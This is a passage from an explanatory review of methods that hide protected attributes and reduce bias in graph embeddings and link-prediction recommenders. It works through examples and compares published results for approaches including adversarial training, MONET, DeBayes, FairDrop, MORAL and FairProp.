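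With a standard graph neural network, this lowered the parity gap between age groups from 11.9 to 4.7 points in a graph of credit-card users. The result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 4.6 points). On Pokec-n, the gap fell from 2.8 to 0.9 points and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 67.2%. For both graphs, Zhu, Xie and colleagues left out the first stage because they found it did more harm than good. A service without any attribute labels couldn't have made that choice, because it couldn't have measured the gap. Their method has no discriminator and doesn't try to remove the attribute from the embedding, so it may help with fairness but offers no privacy.

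Their comparisons do support their warning that using guessed attributes can make results less fair. Fairwos, a method that creates substitutes for the attribute without any true labels, increased the parity gap on Pokec-z from 8.2 to 8.7 points with one type of network and from 3.6 to 6.5 with another. FairGNN starts from some true labels, so this is not direct evidence against it.

If a label-free method worked well enough, it could also weaken a company's legal case for using labels, because Article 4a allows the use of special-category data only when other data isn't sufficient.

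### Guessing what people chose not to reveal

FairGNN hides an attribute by first inferring it for everyone who kept it private. If the attribute were religion instead of region, a service could use data from 200 volunteers to assign a probable religion to tens of thousands of other users. Luo and colleagues object that estimating attributes reconstructs information people may not have wanted to reveal, although their own system also estimates them.

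Once the estimator's guesses exist, employees can misuse them and hackers can steal them, even if anyone with the graph and a few labels could have made the same guesses. Many will also be wrong, so a service may treat people as members of a religion they don't follow. The law probably treats such guesses as sensitive too. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data count as a special category if they indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, and an estimate of religion from a person's friends seems comparable.

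How serious this is depends on the purpose. If the aim is fairer predictions, the service can delete the estimates after training, but it must also delete the estimator, because anyone with the estimator and the graph could reproduce the estimates. If the aim is privacy, the method can protect people only from outsiders who receive the embedding, and it does so by letting the service learn more about the people it protects.

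Randomised response, an old survey technique, can partly solve the problem if people are willing to give imprecise answers. Each user's device could report the true attribute with probability 0.8 and the opposite value otherwise. The service could then never be certain that anyone's answer was true, and the errors would be random by design, as Dai and Wang's theorem requires. The service would still need answers from many people, and detecting a weak leak would take nearly three times as many answers as it would if they were all truthful.

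## Does hiding the attribute make recommendations fairer?

Most of the tests so far measured how well a probe could predict the protected attribute from an embedding, but what users see are the recommendations made from embeddings, such as films, job advertisements and friends. Whether hiding the attribute makes these recommendations fairer depends on how the service produces them from the embeddings and on what counts as fair.

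### From the embedding to the score

Film scores satisfy demographic parity if they depend on a user only through an embedding that is independent of gender. If the embedding retains some information about gender, the difference between the shares of women and men who get a film still can't exceed the best adversary's advantage at guessing gender from the embedding. This is because a rule such as "recommend this film to everyone who scores above 4" divides users using only their embeddings, so an adversary could use the same rule to guess gender, labelling everyone who gets the film a woman. If the best adversary has a balanced accuracy of 0.55, its advantage is 0.10, so a film that reaches 30% of women must reach between 20% and 40% of men. A probe alone can't establish this limit, because a better adversary may exist.

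The guarantee covers only what the service computes from the debiased embedding, so the scores can satisfy parity even when the final lists don't. Suppose a film gets a top score for everyone, but the service leaves out films a user has already seen. If 60% of women and 20% of men have seen the film, it appears on the lists of 40% of women and 80% of men.

Parity is also possible without hiding the attribute. Suppose each user's embedding has one entry for taste and one for gender, the two are unrelated, and every film's embedding has a zero in the gender entry. Gender then has no effect on any score, although anyone with the user embeddings can read it. A service that cares about fairness but not privacy can therefore adjust the scores directly.

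### Predicted ratings on MovieLens

In their 2019 experiments, Bose and Hamilton checked whether hiding attributes also brought the groups' predicted ratings closer together. For each film, they calculated the absolute difference between the average predicted ratings for women and men, then averaged these differences over all films. If one film averages 3.9 for women and 3.5 for men and another averages 3.2 and 3.4, the result is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. Absolute differences prevent films that women like more from cancelling out films that men like more.

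They report that adversarial training drastically reduced this gap, and that the joint system reduced it more than a system trained to hide a single attribute did. They show the size of the reduction only in a bar chart.

The result agrees with the theory, but hiding gender may not fully explain it. The joint system was also less accurate, so its predictions probably reflected individual tastes less closely. When predictions vary less between users, the averages of any two groups move closer together. A recommender that predicted the same rating for everyone would have no gap. Dividing each film's gap by the spread of its predicted ratings would correct for this.

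The measure also averages over about 3,900 films, while a user sees only the few at the top of a list. If 39 films had a one-star gap and the rest had none, the average would be 0.01 stars, even if those 39 were the films the service recommended most often.

### Suggesting friends

When a social network suggests friends, the people at both ends of the link have protected attributes, and segregation becomes a concern. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, warn that a service that mostly suggests people of the same religion or ethnicity can divide a network over time. They propose dyadic parity, which requires scores to be independent of whether two people belong to the same group:

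$$P(\text{score} \mid s_u = s_v) = P(\text{score} \mid s_u \neq s_v).$$

The usual test is whether same-group and different-group pairs have equal average scores.

If we draw pairs at random, an embedding that is independent of gender satisfies dyadic parity. Each person's gender is unrelated to their embedding, so whether two people's genders match is unrelated to their score. If scores are dot products, the women's and men's embeddings only need to have the same average. If **p** is the women's average and **q** is the men's, the average score is **p**·**p** for two women, **q**·**q** for two men and **p**·**q** for a mixed pair. All three are equal when **p** = **q**, and Li and colleagues also bound the gap when the averages are close but not equal.

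In the six-person graph, the ordinary embedding gives same-gender pairs an average score of 0.82 and mixed pairs −0.83. The arrangement that hides gender, with Cleo and Dan at 2 and the others at 1, gives averages of 1.67 and 1.78. A small difference remains because we can't pair a person with themselves, but it disappears in large graphs.

### When candidates are friends of friends

A large network has too many pairs to score them all, so it might consider only friends of friends. Suppose a network has equal numbers of female cyclists, female runners, male cyclists and male runners, and its embedding places every cyclist at 1 and every runner at −1. This hides gender completely, and random pairs have an average score of 0 whether or not their genders match. But the sports clubs are single-sex, while women and men mostly meet at work. Ana, a cyclist, might have these candidates:

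| Friends of Ana's friends | Cyclists (score 1) | Runners (score −1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten women, mostly from her club | 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Ten men, from work | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If the service suggests everyone with a positive score, Ana sees nine women and five men, although no probe could find gender in anyone's embedding. The problem comes from how candidates are chosen. People of the same gender usually become candidates through a shared sport, unlike people of different genders, so same-gender candidates score higher.

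Equal scores won't produce balanced suggestions if the candidates are unbalanced. In the earlier network of 2,000 people, about 80% of friendships are between people of the same gender, so a friend of a friend has the same gender with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A service that suggested friends of friends at random would satisfy dyadic parity among those candidates, but 68% of its suggestions would be same-gender, compared with about 50% if it picked at random from the whole network.

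### A discriminator that sees both people

Masrour, Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Bursting the Filter Bubble*, argue that a discriminator that looks at one person at a time may leave same-group links at an advantage. Their system, FLIP, trains three parts together:

1. DeepWalk, an embedding method, takes random walks through the graph and gives similar lists of numbers to people who appear close together on them.
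2. A small neural network takes two people's embeddings and estimates the probability that they are linked.
3. A discriminator takes the same two embeddings and estimates the probability that the two people have the same gender.

The encoder minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{walk}} + \beta\, L_{\text{link}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{disc}},$$

where the three terms are the parts' own losses, α is 0.1 and β is 0.2. Every second batch updates only the discriminator, so it takes one step for each encoder step, compared with five in Bose and Hamilton's system.

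Half of the training pairs are real links, so the discriminator can detect a pattern like the one in Ana's clubs, where a shared sport goes with a shared gender among people who know each other. On random pairs, however, it detects leaks less well than a discriminator that guesses each person's gender separately. Suppose equal numbers of people are at 1 and −1, and 60% of those at 1 and 40% of those at −1 are women. A discriminator that guesses each person's gender is right 60% of the time. Two people at the same position have the same gender with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two people at different positions have different genders with the same probability, so a discriminator for pairs is right only 52% of the time. If a discriminator can't tell whether two people's genders match, that is therefore weak evidence that each person's gender is hidden.

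Masrour and colleagues measure segregation by modularity, which is the share of links that join people of the same gender, minus the share that random links would produce if everyone kept the same number of friends. In the six-person graph, six of the seven friendships are same-gender, and random links would make half of them same-gender, so modularity is 0.857 − 0.5 = 0.357. Predicting two new friendships, between Ana and Eli and between Bea and Finn, would lower it to 6/9 − 0.5 = 0.167, a reduction of 53%. The reductions in the table compare the predicted network with the real one. A reduction above 100% means the predicted network has fewer same-gender links than random links would produce.

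The table also includes a simpler remedy, which takes DeepWalk's finished predictions and reverses the 3% that would lower modularity most.

| Network | DeepWalk: AUC | DeepWalk: reduction | With reversals: AUC | With reversals: reduction | FLIP: AUC | FLIP: reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch school, 26 pupils | 0.53 | −5% | 0.54 | 13% | 0.66 | 36% |
| Facebook, 1,034 users | 0.95 | 9% | 0.90 | 50% | 0.86 | 35% |
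| Google+, 4,938 users | 0.77 | 17% | 0.73 | 151% | 0.86 | 21% |

On Facebook, reversing a few predictions worked better than FLIP on both measures. On Google+, FLIP predicted links much better than DeepWalk but reduced modularity only slightly more. Its higher AUC probably comes from its neural link predictor, since the DeepWalk version used simple logistic regression. Masrour and colleagues report no results for FLIP without the discriminator, so we can't tell how much the adversarial training contributed. FLIP has a practical advantage because it needs people's genders only during training, while the reversals need them whenever the service makes predictions.

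They also tested preferential attachment, which scores two people by multiplying their numbers of friends, regardless of who those friends are. They consider it the best-balanced of the ordinary methods. It reduced modularity by 46% on Facebook but nearly quadrupled it on Google+, so ignoring everything about people except their number of friends doesn't reliably prevent segregation.

### Unequal treatment behind an equal average

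Dyadic parity groups pairs of women with pairs of men. Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, object that this can hide large differences between the two kinds of pair. Suppose an embedding places 2,000 women at 1 and 1,000 men at 4, and a pair's score is the product of their positions. Two women score 1, two men score 16 and a mixed pair scores 4. There are about four times as many pairs of women as pairs of men, so same-gender pairs average about (4 × 1 + 16)/5 = 4, the same as mixed pairs. Dyadic parity holds, but pairs of men get all the highest scores, and the embedding reveals everyone's gender.

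An embedding that is independent of gender doesn't have this problem with random pairs, because all three kinds of pair have the same average. The objection applies mainly to methods that equalise only the two averages. Masrour and colleagues already named fair representation of each subgroup as a separate goal in 2020, but modularity doesn't measure it.

Mattos and colleagues also object that dyadic parity ignores ranking, although people pay most attention to the first few suggestions. They recommend a measure called NDKL, which compares the mix of pairs in the first *k* suggestions with a target mix, for every *k*:

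$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k} \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}\, D_{\text{KL}}(\hat{\pi}_k \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here π is the target mix, the share of each kind of pair among the graph's existing links, and π̂ₖ is the mix in the first *k* suggestions. *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. The fraction gives earlier positions more weight, and *Z* is the sum of these weights. If the target is half same-gender and half mixed, the order "same, mixed, same, mixed" scores 0.28 and "same, same, mixed, mixed" scores 0.45. The second order scores higher, even though both lists contain the same pairs, because it puts the mixed ones last.

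They also argue that fair embeddings don't necessarily produce fair links. A typical graph neural network gives nearly identical embeddings to a woman and a man whose neighbourhoods look the same, so a third person's predicted link to either one gets about the same score. This is desirable if the service is meant to ignore gender, but it is a limitation if the goal is to suggest more of an under-represented kind of pair, because the system has to distinguish the groups to correct an imbalance between them.

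Their own method, MORAL, therefore uses the attribute openly. It trains a separate link predictor for each kind of pair, then builds the list one suggestion at a time, choosing whichever kind brings the mix closest to the target. On Credit, a graph of 30,000 people with age as the attribute, they report a dyadic parity gap of 0.00 for GraphAIR, which modifies the graph to obtain fairer embeddings, but an NDKL of 0.67, compared with 0.01 for MORAL.

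### What a 2026 reproduction confirmed

Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) repeated much of this work in *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* and found several errors in the released code. The code based the target mix on the number of people in each group instead of the kinds of links, and it calculated parity from the attribute of only one person in each pair. If the published GraphAIR figures came from this code, the parity gap of 0.00 and the NDKL of 0.67 are doubtful. Oldenburg and colleagues retested three competing methods, but not GraphAIR.

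Experiments with corrected code confirmed that dyadic parity misses differences between the two kinds of same-group pair. Varying the balance between these kinds hardly changed the parity gap but changed NDKL substantially. MORAL again had the lowest or tied-lowest NDKL on all six graphs, and on most of them it predicted links about as accurately as the best competitor.

In the replication, though, MORAL's lead was much smaller than in the original paper because the other methods did far better. The original paper reported a precision of 0.00 on Credit and Facebook for DetConstSort, a method that reorders a finished list, meaning that almost none of its top 1,000 suggestions were real links. In the replication, its precision was 1.00 on Credit and 0.97 on Facebook, the same as MORAL's. The three competitors' NDKL was between 0.01 and 0.04, and MORAL's was at most 0.01.

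MORAL chooses pairs using the same divergence that NDKL measures, which gives it an advantage on NDKL. Oldenburg and colleagues therefore added a measure that totals the attention each kind of pair receives over the whole list and compares the totals with the target. MORAL's lead was larger on this measure. On Pokec-n, its distance from the target was 0.002, compared with 0.06 and 0.12 for the two competing methods that could run on a graph of that size.

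They also divided the ages in Credit into as many as ten bands. Ten bands make 55 kinds of pair, and MORAL needs a separate link predictor for each. Its suggestions moved further from the target as the number of bands grew, although precision stayed at 0.97 or higher.

A low NDKL means only that the suggestions have the same mix of same-gender and mixed pairs as the existing links. Oldenburg and colleagues describe this as avoiding amplification of bias, which isn't the same as correcting it. In the network of 2,000 people, matching the existing mix means that about 80% of suggestions are same-gender. Suggesting the same share of same-gender pairs as of mixed pairs would lower this to about 50%, and any figure below 80% would be an improvement as measured by modularity. These measures can therefore rank two services in opposite orders.

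### Disagreements about the aim

Bose and Hamilton justify removing an attribute on the grounds that the user asked for it, but some people who ask a service to ignore their gender may not want recommendations that are fully independent of it. Suppose a woman has given five stars to many romantic comedies, on a service where mostly women do so. An embedding that is independent of gender can't fully record this taste, so the service would partly ignore her own ratings. She may have wanted the service only to stop assuming, from her gender alone, that she likes such films.

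Removing an attribute can also destroy information that people have good reasons to use. For example, nationality helps predict which languages someone speaks, and Fisher and colleagues allow this use through their attribute vectors. Keidar and colleagues would remove gender bias from a system that answers questions about historical figures, but keep gender in medical data, where it can help with diagnosis. They leave the choice to people who know the task, and cite a 2018 warning that debiasing reflects social norms and could become censorship. These objections are strongest when many applications share an embedding, because a single decision to hide an attribute then affects all of them.

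Parity may also be the wrong goal when groups have different needs. *On Dyadic Fairness* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a commentary on Li and colleagues' paper, observes that many people from marginalised communities feel isolated and go online to find others like themselves. A network that didn't favour similar people in its recommendations would serve them badly, and recommending hostile users to them could cause harm.

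The same commentary supports dyadic parity for job advertisements. If a man responds to an advertisement for a software engineer and the network then shows it to people it predicts he is linked to, favouring links between men keeps the advertisement from women. People who are left out lose an opportunity, whereas someone looking for a support group gains little from a balanced list.

Suggestions made at equal rates can also differ greatly in quality, as the ICLR Blog Track commentary notes. In the network of 2,000 people, 8% of same-gender pairs and 2% of mixed pairs are friends. Suppose a service suggests 10% of same-gender pairs, including all the real friendships, and a random 10% of mixed pairs. It satisfies parity, but 80% of its same-gender suggestions are right and only 2% of its mixed ones are. Requiring equal error rates would rule this out, but a service generally can't satisfy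 both parity and equal error rates unless its predictions are uninformative or the two kinds of pair are equally likely to be friends.

The commentary also objects to describing fairness as a trade-off against accuracy, because the test data can contain the bias that debiasing is supposed to remove. If earlier suggestions mostly introduced women to women and men to men, the friendships held back for testing will reflect this, and a fairer service will appear less accurate. The objection is weaker for film ratings, which at least record what users thought of films they had seen, so a higher RMSE means the service predicts their opinions less well.

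Leaving removal to individual requests creates a further problem if some groups ask more often than others. Suppose a service normally recommends an engineering job to 50% of men and 10% of women, but to 30% of either group when their gender is hidden. If 40% of women and 10% of men ask to have their gender hidden, the service recommends the job to 48% of men and 18% of women. The gap falls only from 40 to 30 points, even though the filter works perfectly for everyone who uses it. This may be acceptable if the purpose is to respect each user's choice, but a service that wants to give women and men equal access to jobs can't rely on individual requests.

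## Do other ways of removing the attribute work better?

Adversarial training gives different results from run to run, and an embedding that defeats one discriminator may still reveal the attribute to a stronger one. Several other methods avoid adversarial training, some by removing the attribute from the embedding with a fixed calculation and others by changing the training so that encoding the attribute no longer helps to predict links.

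### Subtracting what the attribute can predict

Palowitch and Perozzi (2019), in *MONET*, give the attribute its own part of the embedding and keep the rest at right angles to it. A small network turns each person's attribute into a few numbers, which form one row of a matrix **Z**. The rest of the person's embedding forms the matching row of a matrix **W**. Both parts help to predict links during training, and the owner can drop **Z** afterwards. The leakage score is

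$$\lVert \mathbf{Z}^\top \mathbf{W} \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is zero when no column of **W** has any linear association with a column of **Z**. MONET makes it zero by subtracting the part of **W** that a linear function of **Z** can predict:

$$\mathbf{W}^{\perp} = \mathbf{W} - \mathbf{Q}\mathbf{Q}^\top \mathbf{W}.$$

The columns of **Q** are perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space of **Z**. For an attribute with two values, this usually amounts to subtracting each group's average from the embeddings of its members.

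In the six-person graph, the women's numbers average 0.91 and the men's −0.91. Subtracting these averages puts Ana and Bea at 0.09, Cleo at −0.18, Dan at 0.18, and Eli and Finn at −0.09. Both groups now average zero, so a logistic regression can't predict gender from the numbers. A neural network still could, because only women are at 0.09 and −0.18. Link prediction also becomes much worse than guessing, with an AUC of 0.14, because Cleo is now on the opposite side of zero from her friends Ana and Bea.

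MONET subtracts at every training step instead of once at the end, so the embedding can adapt. The six numbers then settle at new values, 2 for Cleo and Dan and −1 for the other four. This hides gender from every probe in this small graph because each position has as many women as men, but the AUC is still only 0.5.

Palowitch and Perozzi tested MONET on 1,107 US political blogs joined by 19,034 links, hiding whether each blog was liberal or conservative. Its leakage score was 0.021, against 6,503 for the same embedding method without protection and 4,430 with an adversarial discriminator. These figures exaggerate the difference because the score grows with the square of the embedding's numbers, so it isn't comparable between methods. For example, DeepWalk, which has no protection, scored 2,670, and random numbers, which reveal nothing, scored 283. MONET's score is almost zero because the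 method sets it to zero, so the result confirms that the code works but is little evidence about other kinds of leakage.

A linear classifier predicted political side no better from MONET's embeddings than from random ones. A nonlinear classifier could still predict it from every trained embedding, though it did worst on MONET's. Palowitch and Perozzi built the adversarial version themselves and published the accuracies only as charts. They also didn't test how well the blog embeddings predicted links held back from training.

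Giving the attribute its own part of the embedding doesn't work without the subtraction. The linear classifier still predicted political side from the main part nearly as well as from an ordinary embedding. Both parts start with random numbers and are trained at the same time, so nothing stops the main part from recording politics too.

A second test measured how well MONET preserved useful information. Palowitch and Perozzi added fake ratings to a small MovieLens graph so that one target film would appear similar to ten others, then hid how many known attackers had rated each film. MONET was given only half of the attackers, yet on average fewer than one of the ten films remained among the target's 20 nearest neighbours. With the other methods, about half or more remained. MONET was at least 8.5 times as good as random embeddings at finding the film that most often appeared near a given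 film in random walks through the graph, but less accurate than the unprotected version. Training took about 23% longer than with the separate parts alone. The test didn't compare MONET with adversarial debiasing, because Palowitch and Perozzi's version couldn't handle a numerical attribute.

LEACE, the method for exact linear erasure, gives the same kind of guarantee for a finished embedding while changing it as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. It uses a single linear map, which the owner can apply to new people without knowing their attribute, whereas MONET needs each person's attribute to subtract the right amount. However, LEACE can lose many dimensions when an attribute has many values, while MONET can keep them all. LEACE's published tests used language models, not graphs.

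### Explaining the attribute's influence before training

If another part of the model already accounts for gender's effect on friendships, the embedding has less reason to record gender. Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, do this with a prior, a set of link probabilities calculated before the embedding. The procedure has three steps:

1. Calculate a "biased" prior that gives each person the right expected number of links to each group. If Ana has nine female friends and one male friend, the prior expects the same.
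2. Hold this prior fixed and train the embedding to explain whatever it leaves unexplained.
3. To predict links, replace the biased prior with an "oblivious" one that knows only how many links each person has.

The earlier network of 2,000 people, in which friendship depends on gender and cycling, shows why this can work. The biased prior gives same-gender pairs a friendship probability of 0.08 and mixed pairs 0.02. Whatever their genders, two people who match on cycling are 1.6 times as likely to be friends as the prior implies, and two who don't are 0.4 times as likely. The embedding therefore only needs to record cycling. With an oblivious prior of 0.05 for every pair, the predicted probability of friendship is 0.08 for pairs who match on cycling and 0.02 for the rest.

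The oblivious prior can bring some bias back. If women have more friends than men, a prior based on each person's number of links will favour women. Buyl and De Bie suggest using only the overall density of links in such cases.

Buyl and De Bie compared DeBayes with Bose and Hamilton's adversarial method on a small MovieLens graph and on a graph of 3,980 computer scientists linked by joint papers. On MovieLens, both methods hid gender, age and occupation from linear and nonlinear probes, but DeBayes lost much less AUC. On the co-authorship graph, the adversarial method hid the researcher's continent from a nonlinear probe, which DeBayes failed to do, but again lost far more AUC. They tried removal weights only up to 100 for the adversarial method, because its accuracy had already fallen well below that of the other methods.

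*FairDrop* (Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues, 2021) later repeated the DeBayes test on the same co-authorship graph. A logistic regression predicted the continent with a balanced accuracy of 20.0%, the same as guessing among five values, but a neural network reached 63.9%.

The likely reason is that the prior accounts only for how often each person links to each continent, while researchers also cluster by university and country. If an embedding puts each university's researchers close together, a neural network can learn which clusters are European, even though they don't all lie in one direction. Adversarial training penalises this kind of leak once the adversary detects it, so nobody has to specify the pattern in advance, as they would with a prior.

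DeBayes also scales poorly. It took about 33 minutes to train on this small graph. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Unbiased Graph Embedding with Biased Graph Observations* that, on larger graphs, its embeddings predicted links at close to chance level.

### Learning from a graph without the attribute's influence

Wang and colleagues argue that fooling a discriminator is necessary but not sufficient for an unbiased embedding. Random numbers would fool it too. They instead estimate what the graph would look like if the sensitive attribute had never influenced the links, and learn from that graph.

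They assume that a graph forms in two stages. People first link for reasons unrelated to their attributes, and the attributes then make some kinds of link more common and others rarer. The size of this effect for a given kind of pair is

$$R = \frac{\text{share of links that are of this kind}}{\text{share of all pairs that are of this kind}} .$$

In the network of 2,000 people, 80% of friendships but only half of all pairs are same-gender, so *R* is 1.6 for same-gender pairs and 0.4 for mixed ones. Training multiplies each friendship's loss by 1/*R*, which is 0.625 for same-gender friendships and 2.5 for mixed ones, so the two kinds have equal total weight. If the data include attributes that the embedding may use, their effect stays in the weights. Wang and colleagues prove that the weighted loss equals, on average, the loss on the graph without the sensitive attribute's influence.

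They call this a sufficient condition for an unbiased embedding. A second version adds a penalty when the average score for one kind of pair differs from what it should be without the sensitive attribute. The combined version uses both the weights and the penalty. The table shows how accurately a logistic regression predicted gender and region on the two Pokec samples.

| Sample and attribute | Ordinary | Bose and Hamilton's method | Weights only | Combined | Random numbers |
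|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z: gender | 0.623 | 0.584 | 0.615 | 0.575 | 0.492 |
| Pokec-z: region | 0.820 | 0.722 | 0.678 | 0.636 | 0.497 |
| Pokec-n: gender | 0.524 | 0.524 | 0.519 | 0.516 | 0.508 |
| Pokec-n: region | 0.869 | 0.842 | 0.816 | 0.635 | 0.499 |

The combined version hid both attributes better than the adversarial method on both samples. According to the published charts, it also kept more link-prediction accuracy on Pokec-z for the same degree of hiding. But Wang and colleagues trained their own method to hide one attribute at a time, while the adversarial method had to hide gender, region and age together, which is harder.

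The weights alone left region predictable with 0.816 accuracy on Pokec-n, so the sufficient condition evidently didn't hold. One reason may be that *R* is an average for each kind of pair, so friendships within a village would still cluster people by region after the weighting, just as universities cluster researchers by continent. With a graph neural network, as on Pokec-z, the weights also change only the loss, so the network still computes each person's embedding from the original neighbours.

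The method needs a separate estimate of *R* for every kind of pair, which is a problem when an attribute has many values. The 294 combinations of gender, age and occupation in MovieLens would make 43,365 kinds of pair in a friendship network, and many would have no links. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the attributes as independent and multiplying a separate estimate for each, but attributes such as age and occupation are not independent.

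### Choosing different negative samples

In *A Debiasing Framework for Graph Neural Networks Using Contrastive Learning*, Bhatt changes the negative training samples rather than the weights. If 80% of real friendships are same-gender but only half of the negative samples are, gender helps the model tell them apart. Making 80% of the negative samples same-gender too removes that clue.

The mathematics is similar to that of DeBayes. After enough training, the score for a pair approaches

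$$\mathbf{z}_u \cdot \mathbf{z}_v \approx \log P(u,v) - \log P_0(u,v) + \text{constant},$$

where *P* is the probability of drawing the pair as a real link and *P*₀ is the probability of drawing it as a negative sample. In the network where only gender matters, evenly drawn negative samples lead to scores of log 1.6 = 0.47 for same-gender pairs and log 0.4 = −0.92 for mixed ones. When the negative samples have the same gender mix as the links, both scores are 0. If cycling matters too, the values 0.47 and −0.92 now separate pairs who match on cycling from pairs who don't.

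This approach works with almost any embedding method and hardly changes the training time. Bhatt reports that it leaves less bias and loses less link-prediction accuracy than other methods, but gives no figures and does not compare it with an adversarial method. Bhatt also acknowledges that other attributes linked to the protected one may still carry bias.

### Deleting links at random

FairDrop, the method of Spinelli and colleagues, deletes some of the graph's links before each pass through the data, removing a larger share of those within groups than between them. It keeps a link between groups with probability ½ + δ and one within a group with probability ½ − δ. Spinelli and colleagues set δ to 0.25 in their main tests. In the network of 2,000 people, that would keep three quarters of the mixed friendships and one quarter of the same-gender ones, so the same-gender share would fall from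 80% to 57%. A δ of 0.3 would bring it to half. At the maximum of 0.5, FairDrop would delete every same-gender friendship, and the embedding would be trained as if people avoided their own gender.

The deleted links change on every pass, so training eventually covers most of the graph. The method only uses whether two people belong to the same group, so an attribute with many values adds no work. Training on the co-authorship graph took 50 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for DeBayes.

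FairDrop also hid continent from a neural network much better than DeBayes did, with a balanced accuracy of 34.4% instead of 63.9%, but it hid continent less well from logistic regression (31.6% against 20.0%). On a Facebook network of 4,039 people, the neural network scored 49.9% on gender, no better than guessing. But when Spinelli and colleagues gave it the embeddings of both people in a friendship, it identified their genders with 99.0% accuracy.

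Spinelli and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in the friendship. Another explanation is that the same people appeared in both training and test friendships, since each person had about 44 friends. The network could then have memorised the gender that went with each person's embedding. If so, the 99.0% is weak evidence of how well the attack works on people whose gender the attacker doesn't know. They don't report a test that would show which explanation is right.

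FairDrop had little effect on predicted links. On Cora, a graph of scientific papers with topic as the attribute, the gap in predicted links between same-topic and mixed pairs was 53.5 points without deletion, 56.4 with unbiased deletion and 52.9 with FairDrop. FairDrop raised the AUC from 0.880 to 0.901, but unbiased deletion raised it by as much. These tests also didn't compare FairDrop with an adversarial method.

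### Equalising averages as information spreads

By combining information from neighbours, a graph neural network can reintroduce an attribute that the initial embeddings don't contain. Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, correct for this after every round of combining. They start from APPNP, a network that repeatedly replaces each node's embedding with a blend of its neighbourhood's embeddings and its own starting embedding. After each round, FairProp shifts every member of group *k* by the same amount:

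$$\mathbf{h}_v \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h}_v + \bar{\mathbf{h}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_k ,$$

where **h̄** is the overall average and **h̄**ₖ is the group's average. All groups then have the same average. As with MONET, this requires everyone's attribute.

A single shift at the end would also equalise the two groups' averages, but it would move members of the smaller group further. If groups of 40 and 240 people have averages 0.7 apart, each member of the smaller group moves by 0.6 and each member of the larger one by 0.1. Kariotakis and Konar object that a fairness rule should not burden the groups so unevenly. Shifting after every round spreads the change through the graph, and people with many links to the other group move less than people with few.

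They also bound the dyadic parity gap, the difference in average predicted link probability between same-group and mixed pairs:

$$\text{gap} \;\le\; L\,Q\,\lVert\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\rVert \Big( 2\delta + \sum_k (2\alpha_k + w_k)\,\sigma_k \Big).$$

δ is the largest distance between two groups' average embeddings, and σₖ is the typical distance of group *k*'s members from their own average. *Q* is the maximum length of an embedding. *L* is ¼ for the usual function that turns scores into probabilities. **Σ** has no effect when scores are dot products. The weights αₖ and *w*ₖ depend only on group sizes. αₖ is the share of same-group pairs that lie in group *k*, and *w*ₖ is the share of mixed pairs that include a member of group *k*.

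Earlier bounds, including Li and colleagues', covered the raw scores. Equal group averages equalise the average raw scores, but not necessarily the average probabilities. If half of same-group pairs score 0 and half score 4, while mixed pairs always score 2, both average 2, but the average probabilities are 0.74 and 0.88. The bound therefore includes the spread within groups.

The bound is loose. It allows a gap of 0.5 for two equal groups with the same average embedding, a spread of 0.5 in each group, and embeddings of length at most 1. But the dot products of such embeddings lie between −1 and 1, which gives probabilities between 0.27 and 0.73, so the gap can't exceed 0.46 even without the bound.

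FairProp's measured gaps were much smaller. The next table gives the AUC followed by the parity gap on three citation graphs. FairGNN is Dai and Wang's adversarial method, and FairWire penalises patterns in the graph that lead to unequal link predictions.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary APPNP | 0.908, 0.031 | 0.885, 0.014 | 0.957, 0.081 |
| FairProp | 0.897, 0.003 | 0.875, 0.002 | 0.942, 0.003 |
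| FairGNN | 0.683, 0.008 | 0.808, 0.019 | 0.873, 0.007 |
| FairDrop | 0.922, 0.022 | 0.900, 0.015 | 0.967, 0.060 |
| FairWire | 0.811, 0.000 | 0.817, 0.000 | 0.917, 0.001 |

FairProp nearly closed the gap and lost at most 1.5 points of AUC. FairGNN did worse on both measures on all three graphs. Its results also varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.070 in AUC on Cora, compared with 0.009 for FairProp. An extra penalty on the spread within groups could bring FairProp's gap to zero, but AUC had collapsed by that point because the penalty pulls all embeddings towards one point in the embedding space.

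FairGNN was just as unstable when Kariotakis and Konar used it to predict facts about people. On Recidivism, a graph of 6,172 criminal defendants with race as the attribute, its accuracy at predicting reoffending was 54.0 ± 10.0%, compared with 67.1% for ordinary APPNP and 66.8% for FairProp. On Pokec-z it scored 53.9% against APPNP's 67.6%. In Dai and Wang's own test on Pokec-z, which hid region instead of gender, FairGNN lost only 0.3 points, so poor settings may explain much of the difference. For link prediction, Kariotakis and Konar also had to replace FairGNN's output layer, because its designers built it to classify people.

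The citation graphs are an easy test for FairProp. The protected attribute is whether a paper's topic is numbered odd or even in the data set, so each group on Cora and Citeseer combines several unrelated topics. FairProp can equalise the two groups' averages while leaving each topic in its own cluster, and these clusters help to predict citations. A nonlinear probe could then recover the topic, and therefore the attribute. Kariotakis and Konar report no probes, so their results support using FairProp to equalise predictions but not to hide an attribute.

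### A comparison in which adversarial training did well

Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025), in *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, tested several kinds of method on the NBA graph and the two Pokec samples, using three types of graph neural network. They hid basketball players' countries while predicting salary, and Pokec users' regions while predicting occupation. The methods included FairGNN, Bose and Hamilton's filters and MONET's projection. They also tested edge weighting, which gives more influence to neighbours from under-represented groups, and "fair learning", in which an adversary tries to guess the attribute from the model's prediction instead of the embedding.

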